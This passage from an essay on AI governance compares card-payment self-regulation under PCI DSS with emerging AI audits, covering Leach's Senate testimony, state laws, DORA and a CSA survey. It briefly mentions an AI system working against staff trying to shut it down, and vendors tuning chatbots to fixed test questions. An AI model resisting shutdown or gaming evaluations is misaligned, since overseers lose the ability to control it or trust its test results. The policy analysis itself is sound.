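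The shop needs to ask each question many times. If the new version gets the limit wrong one time in 100, a single try will miss the error 99% of the time. Twenty tries give an 18% chance of catching it, and about 300 give a 95% chance. Somebody also has to judge whether two differently worded answers are equally good. Because this chatbot can issue refunds, the shop should run the test on a copy of its order system and check the payments as well as the replies.

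The test will miss anything nobody thought to ask, including most of what inventive customers and attackers will try. A fixed list of questions has the same weakness as a fixed test website, because a software firm that knows the questions can tune the chatbot to answer them. The shop could keep some questions the same to compare versions, and add new ones from real complaints. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, the shop will notice only if it runs the test on a schedule, perhaps every night.

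A Level 2 certificate doesn't solve this problem, because the model can change the day after the audit. But an auditor can ask for the results of the last few retests and whether the provider ever held back a version that failed. The auditor would learn more from this than from reading the provider's testing policy.

### Assessing the most powerful systems

The CSA also plans to audit protections against much greater harm, using the controls for catastrophic risks that Leach's foundation is drafting. The project, the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, began in June 2026 with support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. The CSA said it covers scenarios such as the loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) described the April plan, which was to develop the testing methods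 by the end of 2026 and hold pilot audits in the first half of 2027. Auditors will have less to learn from than in payments, where years of breaches have shown which controls tend to fail. They can watch staff shut down an AI system in a drill, but that won't show whether staff could do it if the system were working against them.

In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a different kind of assessment when it gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that month, Anthropic likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Assessors inside the company have a better chance than a visiting QSA of noticing what changes between audits, and they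 can tell the public about it. However, METR lacks bank examiners' legal powers and depends on Anthropic's agreement. The firm that sells a café its £30-a-month chatbot certainly couldn't accommodate six resident assessors, and few other companies could.

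## Can an industry standard take the place of law?

Leach gave his fullest answer in February 2014, when he testified for the PCI Council before a Senate subcommittee, weeks after the Target breach became public. In *Statement of Troy Leach* (2014), he accepted that Congress had good reason to look into the recent breaches but argued that they "should not serve as a justification to impose new government regulations".

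### What Leach told the Senate

Leach thought no government agency was likely to match the Council's reach and expertise. More than 1,000 organisations had joined it, including retailers, banks, airlines and technology companies, and they were the ones facing the attacks. They had sent hundreds of comments on the latest revision of PCI DSS, about half of them from outside the United States.

He also expected a government standard to adapt more slowly. The Council revised PCI DSS every three years, an interval its members had chosen, and issued guidance in between. That isn't especially fast, but the Council could revise the standard without a vote in Congress.

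Leach's weakest reason was the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, in which he said Congress had recognised that government should rely on private bodies to develop standards. The Act does tell federal agencies to use private standards where practical, but agencies can also make those standards compulsory by including them in regulations.

Leach mainly wanted the government to go after criminals, with stronger law enforcement worldwide and stiff penalties. He also saw room for Congress to simplify the laws on telling customers about breaches, and to help companies and government share information about threats. None of this would have given a regulator any say over PCI DSS.

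### Who controlled the standard?

Several of the replies in the Senate Banking Committee's *Safeguarding Consumers' Financial Data* (2015) concerned who controlled the standard. Mallory Duncan, general counsel of the National Retail Federation, said that the card companies had used it to push costs onto merchants. For example, merchants had to encrypt card data, but banks didn't have to accept it in encrypted form, so somebody often had to decrypt it first. American cards also still kept their data on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could easily copy. Duncan wanted cards with a chip and a PIN. He also wanted a single federal law on notifying customers of breaches, but he did not ask Congress to write its own security standard.

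Edmund Mierzwinski of U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, compared the Council's standards to disc brakes on a Model T. He believed merchants had only an advisory role at the Council, and he urged the senators to find out whether regulators had any oversight of it. He favoured a federal performance standard that regulators could enforce. It would set the level of security companies had to reach without naming a technology. This partly answers Leach's worry about speed, because Congress would not have to rewrite the rule whenever a better chip became available. But a shop would still need something like PCI DSS to know which security measures to take.

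Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Leach why the United States should leave standards to private organisations when it had fallen so far behind Europe on chip cards. He called this "a very fair question" and pointed to American fraud monitoring and other technologies that cost merchants less. When she asked why the country hadn't adopted chip and PIN, he replied that this was probably not a question for a standards body.

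This was a reasonable reply, since the Council did not issue cards. Leach was also right that chips would not have stopped the theft at Target, and Mierzwinski agreed. But his argument about speed has limits, because however quickly the Council revised its standard, shoppers would carry magnetic-stripe cards until the card brands and banks decided otherwise.

Senator Mark Kirk later asked in writing whether large retailers should face more audits and oversight. Leach answered that enforcement was not the Council's job, and that each merchant agreed with its bank or a card brand on how often it would be assessed. He recommended that retailers follow PCI DSS and add stronger encryption, but he did not say whether anyone should watch them more closely. Leach made a decent case for letting the industry write the standard, but said much less about whether the industry should also enforce it.

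### A voluntary standard that shops can't refuse

PCI DSS applies to merchants through contracts, so in theory a shop can decline it. The shop might survive the card networks' penalties, passed on by its bank, but many shops would struggle to last a month on cash alone if the bank closed their account.

Duncan told the senators that after a breach, even retailers certified as compliant faced fines, demands to cover fraudulent purchases, and higher fees on later card sales. He said threats of these penalties could start before investigators knew what had happened, and that no independent organisation decided who was to blame. Duncan was speaking for the companies that paid, but his complaint about procedure is serious. A merchant can usually appeal to a court against a regulator's fine, but to contest a charge from its bank, it has to argue about a contract it had little part in writing.

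The networks could also change who paid for fraud, with no vote by a legislature, and they eventually used this power to push American shops towards chips. From October 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would have to bear some losses that the networks' payment guarantee had previously covered. Duncan expected the new terminals to cost retailers billions of dollars.

These private penalties did less to help the banks that had to replace customers' cards. James Reuter, who testified for the American Bankers Association, estimated that a community bank typically recovered 5 to 10 cents on the dollar after someone else's breach.

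Two of the three states that wrote parts of the card standard into law dealt with this problem directly. Minnesota's 2007 law bans businesses from keeping the most sensitive card data after a purchase, much as PCI DSS does, and makes violators pay the banks' costs after a breach. Washington's 2010 law makes large businesses pay for replacement cards if their carelessness led to a breach, but exempts those that had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year.

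Nevada went further, and since 2010 has required businesses that take cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. A business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless it caused the breach deliberately or through gross negligence.

Nevada's law avoids much of the conflict that Leach saw between regulation and speed, because a merchant's legal duty changes whenever the Council issues a new version of the standard. But this lets the card brands' own Council decide what Nevada's law requires. Protecting compliant merchants from liability also gives careless merchants more reason to seek a lenient assessor.

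### Who could do the card networks' job for AI?

No company controls access to AI the way Visa controls access to its payment network, so any comparison is speculative. Large buyers are the most obvious candidates for Visa's role. A bank can refuse to buy from an AI provider that hasn't had an outside audit, and if enough banks did, providers would find the audit hard to avoid. A café that bought the same service as the banks would benefit too. But each large buyer sets its own terms, and a provider that sells only to cafés could ignore those terms.

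Cloud platforms look more like card networks, because many businesses reach AI models through a few platforms. A platform could require every model it offers to pass an assessment and remove those that fail. But the big platforms also sell their own AI, so they would be policing both themselves and their rivals. They may lose little when a customer's chatbot leaks data, and they could not enforce the requirement on a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines.

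Insurers do lose money when a policyholder has a costly accident, so they have a better reason to check. They could charge less to firms that pass an audit. But to set the price, they need to know how often AI systems fail and which controls help, and there isn't much history to learn from. An insurer can also exclude AI from the policy, which protects only the insurer.

Regulators already have some of the necessary power in finance. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, lets them supervise important technology suppliers directly. By November 2025 they had designated 19 suppliers as critical, which face penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), a condensed version of a study of cloud and AI in financial services. The CSA thinks DORA also partly explains why more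 firms now plan how they would leave a cloud supplier, an area where its 2023 survey found firms weak. DORA is probably the closest thing AI has to Visa's rules, but it covers only suppliers to finance.

Private enforcement is also limited because enforcers mostly care about losses that they or their customers would bear. They had reason to police card fraud because much of the cost fell on banks and merchants inside the payment system. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have no contract with the company that built the model or with anyone who sold access to it. Buyers and platforms would then have little commercial reason to insist on better controls, unless the law made them pay for the damage.

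### What the CSA asked of regulators in 2026

In his 2023 keynote, Leach presented the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) AI guidance as a complement to regulation. The 2026 report contains specific requests to regulators. Leach was one of its lead authors, according to the CSA's June press release announcing it, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026).

The report draws on an online survey of 340 people who worked in financial services, which ran from 15 January to 1 March 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) recruited them through its members, its financial services working group, partner organisations and industry events. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey, and the report recommends the type of technology that Anjuna sells. The CSA fairly describes the results as directional. The summary puts strong or moderate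 support from senior leaders at 91%, but the detailed figures add up to 81%.

In the survey, 39% of respondents said their organisations used the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, while 24% chose the CSA's own AI Controls Matrix and 21% chose ISO/IEC 42001. More respondents, 62%, used the older ISO/IEC 27001. The CSA's matrix has caught on quickly, since it was less than eight months old when the survey closed, but people recruited through the CSA are more likely than most to use it.

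Many firms combine several AI frameworks, so none yet has the position that PCI DSS has in payments. The most popular one in the survey came from NIST, a government agency, although its use is voluntary. Leach told the Senate in 2014 that any government standard for card data would probably be less effective than the industry's. NIST's lead shows that a government body can write a framework the industry will use, though not that the framework works better.

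Twenty per cent of respondents reported AI security incidents, and another 21% weren't sure whether they'd had any. Nearly a third skipped the question, perhaps because of rules about reporting incidents, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, a firm that doesn't know whether it has had an incident can't report it to a regulator or an insurer, and its controls will be hard to judge.

Of the respondents, 36% named unclear regulatory requirements as a barrier to adopting AI, while 54% named privacy and security and 45% named a lack of expertise. In the report, the CSA asks regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI, develop procedures for examining it, and train examiners to use them. It suggests that regulators consider requiring firms to keep an inventory of the AI systems they use for important functions. Regulators oversee firms' dependence on a few cloud suppliers,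 and the CSA suggests they consider extending that oversight to the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products.

The CSA used an AI agent, with human expert review, to produce the trend analysis that leads up to these recommendations. The recommendations are best read as the report's proposals, not Leach's personal views.

Leach's role and his subject both changed between the 2014 testimony and the 2026 report, so the report should not be read as a retraction. In 2014 he spoke for the body that wrote PCI DSS, which the card brands already enforced. The 2026 report is mostly about financial firms that regulators already supervise, and about AI standards that have no equivalent of the card brands to enforce them. Someone could consistently want the industry to write the controls and regulators to check them. But direct oversight of model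 companies would go well beyond the law enforcement and information sharing that Leach asked for in 2014.

According to the report, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, take full effect on 2 August 2026. That was the law when the CSA announced the report, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

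### The case for private AI standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a fuller case for private standards than Leach did in 2014. It argues that they would work better than the regulation governments can realistically produce, without claiming that they are ideal. The people who build AI systems know more about them than regulators do, and usually learn of new developments sooner. Different industries can try different standards and drop the ones that fail. A private standard can also apply across borders without a treaty.

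Their best examples are of legislation that technology overtook. EU officials drafted the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have a particular use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. A California bill would have put duties on developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power.

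These are good arguments against writing technical details into a statute, but weaker ones against a law like Nevada's, which leaves the details to a standard that its authors can revise. Private bodies can be slow as well. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply.

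Mueller and Yoo admit that a voluntary standard may not change what companies do. A company has a good reason to adopt a standard that makes its product work with other products, but less reason to adopt one that reduces bias, since doing so costs money and may not bring in any sales. However, they argue that ordinary law still applies to AI. A company that harms someone through carelessness can face a lawsuit, and a court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. An AI provider that publishes false answers in the CSA's registry might therefore risk legal action as well as embarrassment, at least in the United States.

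The other weakness Mueller and Yoo concede is industry capture, in which companies shape a standard to suit themselves. Large companies can pay specialists to work on standards full time, while a charity may struggle to send anyone to the meetings. A big firm could also support requirements that it can easily afford but its smaller rivals can't. Mueller and Yoo point out that companies lobby regulators too, and that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers often want different things.

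They also suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants. If civil society groups make up 15% of a standards body, the other 85% can sometimes declare a consensus over civil society's objections. A separate threshold for each group would prevent this. A similar rule at the PCI Council would have given merchants a veto, which is much more power than the advisory role Mierzwinski described.

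Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on the threat of regulation, expecting companies to adopt stricter standards voluntarily if they believe the government will otherwise step in. They also note that hostility to federal agencies has risen sharply under the second Trump administration, and count this in favour of private standards, which need fewer officials to run. But that hostility also makes the threat of regulation less believable, which gives companies less reason to adopt standards that cost them money.
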